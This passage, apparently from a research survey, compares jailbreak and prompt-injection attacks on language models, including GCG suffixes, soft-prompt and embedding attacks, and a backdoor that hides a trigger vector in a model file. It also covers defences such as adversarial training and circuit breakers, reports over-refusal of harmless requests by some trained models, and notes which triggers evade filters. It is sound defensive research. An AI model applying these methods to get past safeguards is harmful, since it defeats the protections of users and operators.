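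Akar tested transfer between relatives with both harmful requests and the harmless German task. Each row below gives success on the same requests or questions that Akar used to find the suffix:

| Suffix found on | Tested on | Harmful answers, 22 categories | Harmful answers, 4 categories | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B | 45.5% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-1.1-2B | 9.1% | 5.0% | 65.0% |
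| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.5% | 35.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8% | 40.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 9.1% | 25.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 65.0% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 4.5% | 10.0% | 95.0% |

The samples are small, with 22 requests in the first column of harmful answers and 20 in the second, so the 0% and 10% for Gemma-2-9B differ by two replies. The refusal transfer rates are also hard to distinguish from Akar's no-suffix rates, except on Qwen2.5-1.5B and perhaps Qwen3-4B.

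Readable text transferred much better on the German task. When Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite the Gemma-2-2B suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, success on Gemma-2-9B rose from 5% to 100%, though the two figures come from different sets of questions. This is probably because any capable model can follow a readable hint to write in German. Safety training teaches models to decline readable harmful requests, and the same rewriting did not help overcome refusals. Gemma-2-9B still gave harmful answers to only about 5% of requests.

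### Moving a string, retokenising it and spotting it

Success can also depend on whether the string comes before or after the request. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised separate strings for each position. Suffixes succeeded more often than prefixes on Mistral-7B (94% versus 71%), but less often on Qwen2.5-7B (45% versus 60%). The differences on the other three models were eight percentage points or less. In Akar's German experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the best prefix setting succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a suffix.

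The effect of position was largest when strings from other models reached Vicuna:

| String found on | Optimised and sent as a prefix | Optimised and sent as a suffix | Optimised as a suffix, success in either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 48% | 15% | 52% |
| Mistral | 52% | 19% | 63% |
| Llama 2 | 54% | 24% | 73% |

Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that testing a single position underestimates the risk. The attack gets two tries in the last column, but a second try in the same position would probably not have added 36 to 49 points. The particular string also seems to have mattered little, since prefixes from four different models all succeeded about half the time, and strings optimised as suffixes did about as well when moved to the front. Vicuna may simply refuse less often when unrelated text comes before a request. A random string of the same length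 would be a good control.

A token string can also change on the way to the model. GCG works with token IDs, but a user sends text, which the receiving tokeniser may split differently. Suppose the search chooses the tokens "un" and "happy". The tokeniser may read them as the single token "unhappy", in which case the model never receives the sequence that the search tested. A search program can catch this by converting each candidate to text and back, then discarding any that change.

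Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked even on models with entirely different vocabularies, so their effect can't have depended wholly on the exact tokens. But a success rate measured by feeding token IDs directly to a model may overstate how often the same string works when typed into a chat window.

A simple filter can flag even an intact string by its high perplexity. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* that gibberish strings also transfer poorly because they are overfitted to one model.

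### Where a model does accept vectors

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its input vectors completely, so they can use a soft prompt to remove refusals on their own copy without affecting anyone else's. There seems to be no publicly documented misuse of this kind, but it would happen on private machines, where outsiders couldn't see it.

Models that accept images or sound give users indirect control over vectors, because an encoder turns the user's pixels or sound wave into vectors. The attacker can reach only vectors that the encoder can produce, but needs no special access to upload the finished file. Carlini and colleagues' altered images, described earlier, show that this can work when the attacker has the model's gradients. To use such an image on a closed service, the attacker would have to optimise it on another model and hope that it transfers. The known cases of optimised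 images controlling a chat model are demonstrations rather than real-world attacks.

Soft-prompt attacks are hard to carry out through retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a model answer. Most of these systems use vectors only to find relevant documents and then paste the text into the prompt, so the model still receives tokens. A few save space by giving the model a compressed vector in place of the text, but the operator's encoder computes that vector, so an attacker who writes a document controls only its wording. Someone who could write to the vector database could insert any vector, but no real attack of this kind appears to be public.

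The remaining route lets an attacker put a soft prompt into a model that other people run. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) optimised one soft token and stored it in the model file as the embedding of an ordinary token. Whenever that ordinary token appears in the input, the model uses the attacker's vector. Users can therefore trigger the soft prompt by typing the token, but only if they are running a copy of the altered file.

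In a harmless test, the researchers trained the vector on ten examples to make models answer like a pirate. The four altered models answered 84% to 99% of new questions this way. Without the trigger token, the models scored the same as before on a standard set of language tests, because the rest of the file was unchanged.

Yang and colleagues also compared their attack, which uses a single vector, with GCG, which uses a string of tokens, on 100 harmful requests. Their attack succeeded on 96 with Vicuna-7B and 60 with Llama 2, while GCG succeeded on 51 and 21. The comparison probably understates GCG's success rate. Yang and colleagues cut its batch from 512 candidates to 128 because of limited memory, and Zou and colleagues had reported that GCG succeeded on 98% and 84% of new requests to the same two models.

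Whoever publishes the model file controls the vector, and many people download models from third parties, so the danger is plausible. Yang and colleagues found that one user's compressed version of Llama 2 had about 248,000 downloads in March 2024, compared with 1.4 million for Meta's own. They demonstrated the attack but don't report finding an altered file in circulation.

Such a trigger can be much harder to notice than a GCG string. A filter that removes improbable words caught an isolated "é" 99% of the time, but caught "Thanks." or "Thx." only 3% of the time. Comparing the embedding matrix with the developer's original would expose the altered row. After fine-tuning or compression, many rows may differ slightly, which would make the altered one harder to identify.

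### What works against defended models now

The strongest recent attacks on defended models mostly use text written by people or by other models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, and others aim to stop prompt injections, in which text planted in a document or message makes the model act against the user's wishes.

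They used four kinds of attack. The first used gradients and produced real tokens. In the second, a language model proposed texts and learned from their scores through reinforcement learning. The third kept a population of texts and had a language model rewrite the promising ones. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

For most defences, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced them had usually reported rates near zero. Two defences based on careful prompting stopped all but about 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but the rewriting search got past both more than 95% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary instructions or company policies.

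Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and recommend searching in text directly. They seem to mean that these attacks are inconsistent, since their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one defence that adds an optimised prompt, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, so their results don't rank the methods with equal resources.

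Human participants did best, collectively succeeding every time on a selected set of scenarios and defences where the rewriting search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares one program with hundreds of people, any of whom could supply the winning text, so it is weak evidence of a typical person's skill. The collective result is still relevant to public chatbots, which also face many people at once.

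In the original GCG experiments, when a suffix failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the request. Nearly all of the failed attacks then worked.

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested published defences rather than complete commercial services. One exception was Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, which they tested in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rewriting search succeeded more than 90% of the time, but it received the filter's decisions and any confidence scores as feedback, which an ordinary chatbot user might not see.

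## Defences tested against both attacks

Developers can train a model on adversarial token strings to make it resist them, but running GCG at every training step takes an enormous amount of computation. Soft perturbations take much less, but a model trained on them may learn to resist only those. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the resistance carries over to text.

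### Adversarial training with soft perturbations

Adversarial training alternates between two optimisations. The inner one attacks the current model, and the outer one changes the model's weights so that the attack fails. In the main method of Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT, the inner attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. If $e$ is the embedded request and $y$ the reply that the attacker wants, the attack looks for

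$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \log p_\theta(y \mid e + \delta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the length of each added vector. The outer optimisation then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid e + \delta^*) \;+\; \log p_\theta(y \mid e + \delta^*) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a \mid q),$$

averaged over the training data. Here $r$ is a refusal and $a$ is a good answer to an ordinary request $q$. The first term makes the refusal more probable under attack, the second makes the attacker's reply less probable, and the third keeps the model useful.

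The same procedure could protect a model's answer to a sum. The inner attack would slightly move the six embeddings of "What is two plus two?" to make "It is five" as probable as possible. The outer optimisation would then update the model to make "It is four" more probable and "It is five" less probable with the embeddings in their new positions. The next attack would target the updated model.

The second term has no lower limit, because a probability can keep shrinking towards zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it became very low. They therefore almost stopped training on either of the first two terms once that term fell below a set value.

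CAT sets $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 30% of the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model, and runs the inner attack for ten steps, which takes ten forward and ten backward passes per example. R2D2, an earlier method from the HarmBench paper, trains on GCG suffixes instead. It runs only five GCG steps per example, but these take 2,570 passes, about 128 times as many as CAT uses. Over a whole training run, R2D2 takes about 166 million passes, roughly 700 times CAT's 234,000, partly because it trains for longer on larger batches.

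A variant called CAPO doesn't use the ordinary requests. It compares the model under attack with the original model without an attack. The training target is a fixed rise in the odds of the refusal over the attacker's reply, about 7.4-fold with the settings for Gemma. Exceeding this target increases the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with GCG and with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. They used 40 HarmBench requests, so one request is worth 2.5 percentage points. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, and with 40 harmless requests such as "Tell me a story":

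| Model | Adversarial training | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
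| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 42.5% | 0% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 6.04 | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

Resistance to small soft perturbations carried over to GCG on every model. But resistance to PAIR improved greatly on Zephyr, slightly on Mistral and not at all on Phi-3 with CAT.

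The perturbations caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40. With one perturbation step instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points.

All the trained models lost some conversation quality, from 0.2 points on Llama 2 to 1.8 on Zephyr. R2D2 scored low on harmless requests because the harmful requests in its training data are mostly commands, and it seems to have learned to refuse anything phrased as a command. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Judged by GCG's success rate alone, R2D2 would have looked like one of the best models in the table.

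### Why small perturbations help against tokens

The set-inclusion argument can't explain these results, because it assumes that the soft attack can reach the embedding of every token. CAT's perturbations are usually too small for that. Two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart, while CAT moves each embedding by at most 0.3 times the average length. CAT also changes only the request's embeddings, whereas GCG adds new tokens after them. A model could therefore resist every perturbation of this size and still comply with a request that has a GCG suffix.

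Fu and Wang (2026) offer a first theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a linear Transformer, a simplified network without softmax in its attention. The model receives example inputs paired with their outputs under an unknown linear function, then predicts the output for a new input. During training, an attacker shifts the embedded examples by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the last few examples before the model embeds them, much as a suffix changes the end of a prompt.

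Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error under the test attack, and this bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. So for this model, training on embeddings improves the guarantee for attacks on inputs, though the error itself may not fall. The theorem also covers only inputs that are continuous vectors, so it doesn't extend to tokens.

The limit depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Suppose training covers embedding changes of length up to 0.5, and the attacker changes an input by 0.1. If the matrix stretches that direction by a factor of 2, the embedding moves by 0.2, which is within the range covered by training, but a factor of 10 moves it by 1, which is outside that range. Very small singular values also weaken the guarantee. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT that makes the singular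 values more equal. They report a better balance between robustness and usefulness in tests of six real chat models against six attacks.

### Readable attacks that soft training misses

*MixAT* (2025) gives a less favourable picture of CAT, because its tests include more kinds of text. A request counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. The attacks include GCG, PAIR and PAP, which paraphrases a request using techniques of persuasion. The last column shows the share of questions answered on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. All the results are for Zephyr-7B:

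| Training material | GCG | PAP | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Soft perturbations (CAT) | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Latent perturbations, version 1 | 45% | 62.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Latent perturbations, version 2 | 20% | 30% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
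| PAP paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Soft perturbations around paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes added | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on soft perturbations protected the model well against GCG but only moderately against paraphrases. Training on paraphrases had the opposite result. A likely reason is that a GCG suffix leaves the request intact and adds text after it, while a paraphrase changes the request itself, often by more than a small shift in its embeddings can imitate.

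MixAT combines the two by paraphrasing the request and then perturbing the embeddings of the paraphrase, so the perturbations cover regions around several versions of the request. Alternating between paraphrases and perturbed original requests also worked fairly well, but it left 22.5% of requests open to at least one attack, compared with 15% for MixAT, and cut the share of harmless questions answered to 47.2%. Adding GCG suffixes improved robustness further but took eight times as much computation.

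Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation from the input embeddings to the activations in the model's hidden layers. The two versions in the table differ in how they try to preserve ordinary behaviour. On Zephyr, version 1 remained useful but barely resisted attacks. Version 2 resisted them better, but its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 56.2% to 22.9%, no better than guessing.

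The method looks much better on Llama-3-8B. GCG's success rate was 0% against the latent-trained model that the method's developers published, compared with 47.5% against the original model. At least one attack worked on 40% of requests, down from 90%. The latent-trained model answered 63.6% of the dangerous-sounding questions, down from 98%. *MixAT* also reports a repeat of the training, after which GCG succeeded 17.5% of the time and at least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests. The published result may therefore depend on training details that are hard to reproduce.

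The PAIR results also conflict between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR broke CAT's version of Zephyr 10% of the time and R2D2's 60% of the time (their text gives 40%). *MixAT* reverses the ranking, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. PAIR's success rate depends on which language model does the rewriting and how many attempts it gets, so it is hard to interpret without those settings. Both papers report the same GCG success rates, 5% for CAT and 0% for R2D2.

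### Circuit breakers and the argument about fair tests

Circuit breakers, which Zou and other researchers introduced in 2024, target the model's activations rather than its replies. Training pushes the activations that accompany a harmful reply away from their original directions, while keeping the activations for ordinary text nearly unchanged. A model that starts to comply with a harmful request should therefore produce nonsense. The trained models resisted token attacks well, and an embedding attack also had a low success rate in the original tests. Later that year, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler overcame the defence by making a few changes to the embedding attack.

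Che and colleagues found a similar contrast in their unlearning tests of the same training method, Representation Rerouting. Text attacks recovered almost none of the hazardous knowledge, while tampering recovered most of it.

Defenders of circuit breakers can object that users of a chat service can't send vectors. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) calls soft tokens in general an "unrealistic attack model" because standard access to a model doesn't allow them. The objection is reasonable if the developer claims only that the model resists text attacks. It fails if the developer releases the weights and claims that the safeguards will hold, or if the developer reports resistance to embedding attacks as a finding, as the circuit-breaker researchers did.

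Unlimited vectors are also hard to use for comparing defences, because they break nearly every model. Xhonneux and colleagues ran an unlimited embedding attack on all their models, and the target loss fell to zero on every one, including those that GCG could break only 5% of the time. The attack couldn't distinguish models that differ greatly in their resistance to text attacks. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model, so resistance to soft prompts alone would be of limited use against that person.

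Unlimited attacks are still useful for checking that the attack itself works. Some defences appear strong only because they make the gradient useless to the optimiser, while inputs that break the model still exist. If an unlimited attack reaches zero loss, the gradient is usable. Xhonneux and colleagues use unlimited attacks for this check and attacks within the $\varepsilon$ limit to measure how much the training helped. The first tests of circuit breakers show the risk of skipping the check, since the low success rate came from a weak attack.

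A limited soft attack may also predict the results of GCG. Across versions of Gemma with different CAPO settings, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between loss under their limited attack and loss under GCG. The evidence is thinner than the correlation suggests, because their $p$-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation would give with only four models, and all the models came from the same original model and training method.

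### Soft tokens against models that reason

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI studied letting a model reason more before it answers, a defence that involves no adversarial training. They tested it on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, using two-digit addition, two-digit multiplication and harder problems from a mathematics test set. Each prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, and the attacker controlled only the text or vectors between them. The attacker wanted one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

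The researchers collected the model's own reasoning on a set of training problems, then optimised the soft tokens to maximise the probability of that reasoning followed by the wrong answer. They tested the resulting tokens on new problems. When they used several unrestricted soft tokens, the success rate quickly approached 100%. When they used only one, longer reasoning reduced the attacker's success on nearly all the tasks. The model did worst when the problem was relatively hard and the attacker's goal relatively easy.

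The unrestricted vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings. In many Transformers, a vector this long could keep almost the same direction through the whole network. No typed token could do this, because the layers continually change ordinary tokens. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and rescales the vector before using it. Adding an output of length 1, at right angles, turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but turns a vector of length 1,000 by only 0.06 degrees. OpenAI hasn't published the design of these models, so this is only a possible explanation of why the vectors grew.

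Zaremba and colleagues then repeatedly shortened the vectors to the average length of a real embedding during optimisation. They tested these capped soft tokens on multiplication, where the attacker's goal was to make the model output the correct answer plus one. More reasoning again reduced the attacker's success, but with enough capped tokens the attack still worked quite well at every level of reasoning tested. They are less confident that this was the strongest possible attack, because the cap made the optimisation harder. The cap also excludes real tokens with longer-than-average embeddings, so the results aren't an upper bound on text attacks.

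On the same arithmetic tasks, a text attack was less successful against long reasoning. It filled the space between the tags with many example problems answered the way the attacker wanted. For any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

Longer reasoning may help the model notice that the material between the tags is meant to mislead it. But the soft-token optimiser must also make a longer text probable, so part of the benefit could come from the harder search. The models sometimes reasoned for longer when given capped soft tokens, so the attack didn't work by cutting the reasoning short.

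### A separate channel for control

Most models receive instructions and untrusted text through the same input. Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-3B, a model with a second input for control. A separate encoder receives a list of concepts that the next stretch of text should contain or avoid. The part of the model that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it.

They tested whether an attacker could undo this control. They steered the model to include a concept, such as electrical circuits, in its replies, and the attacker added a suffix meant to remove the concept. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence. The test covers steering of topic or style, so it gives no direct evidence about refusals.

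For comparison, Castillo and colleagues put the steering instruction in the prompts of two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B. They also fine-tuned a version of Pythia-2.8B to follow steering written in its prompt as either a plain instruction or a list of concepts.

They used two text attacks that needed only the model's replies. In one, called GEPA, a language model proposed up to eight suffixes per concept and kept a new one only if it lowered the score. In the other, a second model learned by reinforcement learning to write suffixes of 64 tokens. The soft-prompt attacks used four soft tokens, either free or restricted to the convex hull. These are the shares of the original concept score that remained, over 50 concepts:

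| Model and source of steering | GEPA text | Learned text | Free soft tokens | Convex-hull soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from example texts | 92% | 96% | 81% | 91% |
| Mancelle-3B, from a description | 88% | 98% | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on instructions | 85% | 69% | 33% | 33% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on concept lists | 73% | 82% | 36% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 26% | 22% | 45% | 51% |
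| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 19% | 29% | 34% | 50% |

On Pythia, soft prompts exposed a weakness that the text attacks mostly missed. Under GEPA, a text attack, the version fine-tuned on instructions ended with a concept score of 1.41, compared with 1.23 for Mancelle-3B steered from examples. With free soft tokens, the scores were 0.56 and 1.06 respectively. A developer who tested only with GEPA would therefore have picked the model that was easier to break with soft prompts.

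On Qwen and SmolLM3, however, both text attacks removed more of the steering than four free vectors did. This contradicts Castillo and colleagues' description of the soft-prompt attack as an upper bound on token attacks. The bound holds only for the best soft prompt of the same length on the same objective, and the comparison met none of these conditions. The text suffixes were much longer than four tokens. The researchers optimised them on the same instructions used in the final test, while the soft prompts had to work on new instructions. The text attacks aimed directly at the concept score, whereas the soft prompts only made sample replies without the concept more probable. The soft-prompt search was also still improving when it stopped after 64 steps.

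The text attacks had another advantage on these two chat models, which follow written instructions well. A single suffix proposed by GEPA, a plain-English request to leave out the concept, cut the concept score by half or more. The soft-prompt attack had to achieve the same effect with four vectors instead of a clear sentence.

Pythia's weakness to soft prompts doesn't prove that short token strings would work equally well against it. Mancelle-3B is the only model on which Castillo and colleagues tried to turn convex-hull soft prompts into text, by keeping the real token with the largest weight at each position. On 20 concepts, the soft prompts removed 10% of the steering and the resulting tokens removed 1%.

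Mancelle-3B's result depends on how much of each soft token the attacker controls. Each token in this model supplies 15 vectors, one at the input and 14 "value embeddings" at later layers. In the main test, Castillo and colleagues let the attacker choose only the input vector and calculated the other 14 from the real tokens most similar to it, reasoning that the comparison models lack these extra inputs. When the attacker could choose all 15, the model kept only 28% of its steering.

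Almost all of that damage came from the value embeddings. On 20 concepts, optimising only the 14 value embeddings left 25% of the steering, while optimising only the input vector left 77%. Mancelle-3B rescales the input vector immediately, so only its direction matters, but it adds the value embeddings without rescaling them, so the attacker can make them any length. More than a third of the numbers in the optimised value embeddings lay outside the range found in real tokens. No typed text could produce these embeddings, but someone with the weights could easily insert them.

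The comparison models also differ from Mancelle-3B in training data and design, so it is unclear how much of its resistance comes from the separate channel. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained a 400-million-parameter version alongside two ordinary models with the same data and training recipe. After every text and soft-prompt attack, the small Mancelle steered from examples had a concept score of at least 1.25, while the ordinary models had at most 0.93. But the ordinary models scored at most 0.91 even without an attack, and they kept about the same share of their steering as the small Mancelle. At this size, the separate channel clearly made steering stronger, but there is little evidence that it made a given amount of steering harder to remove.
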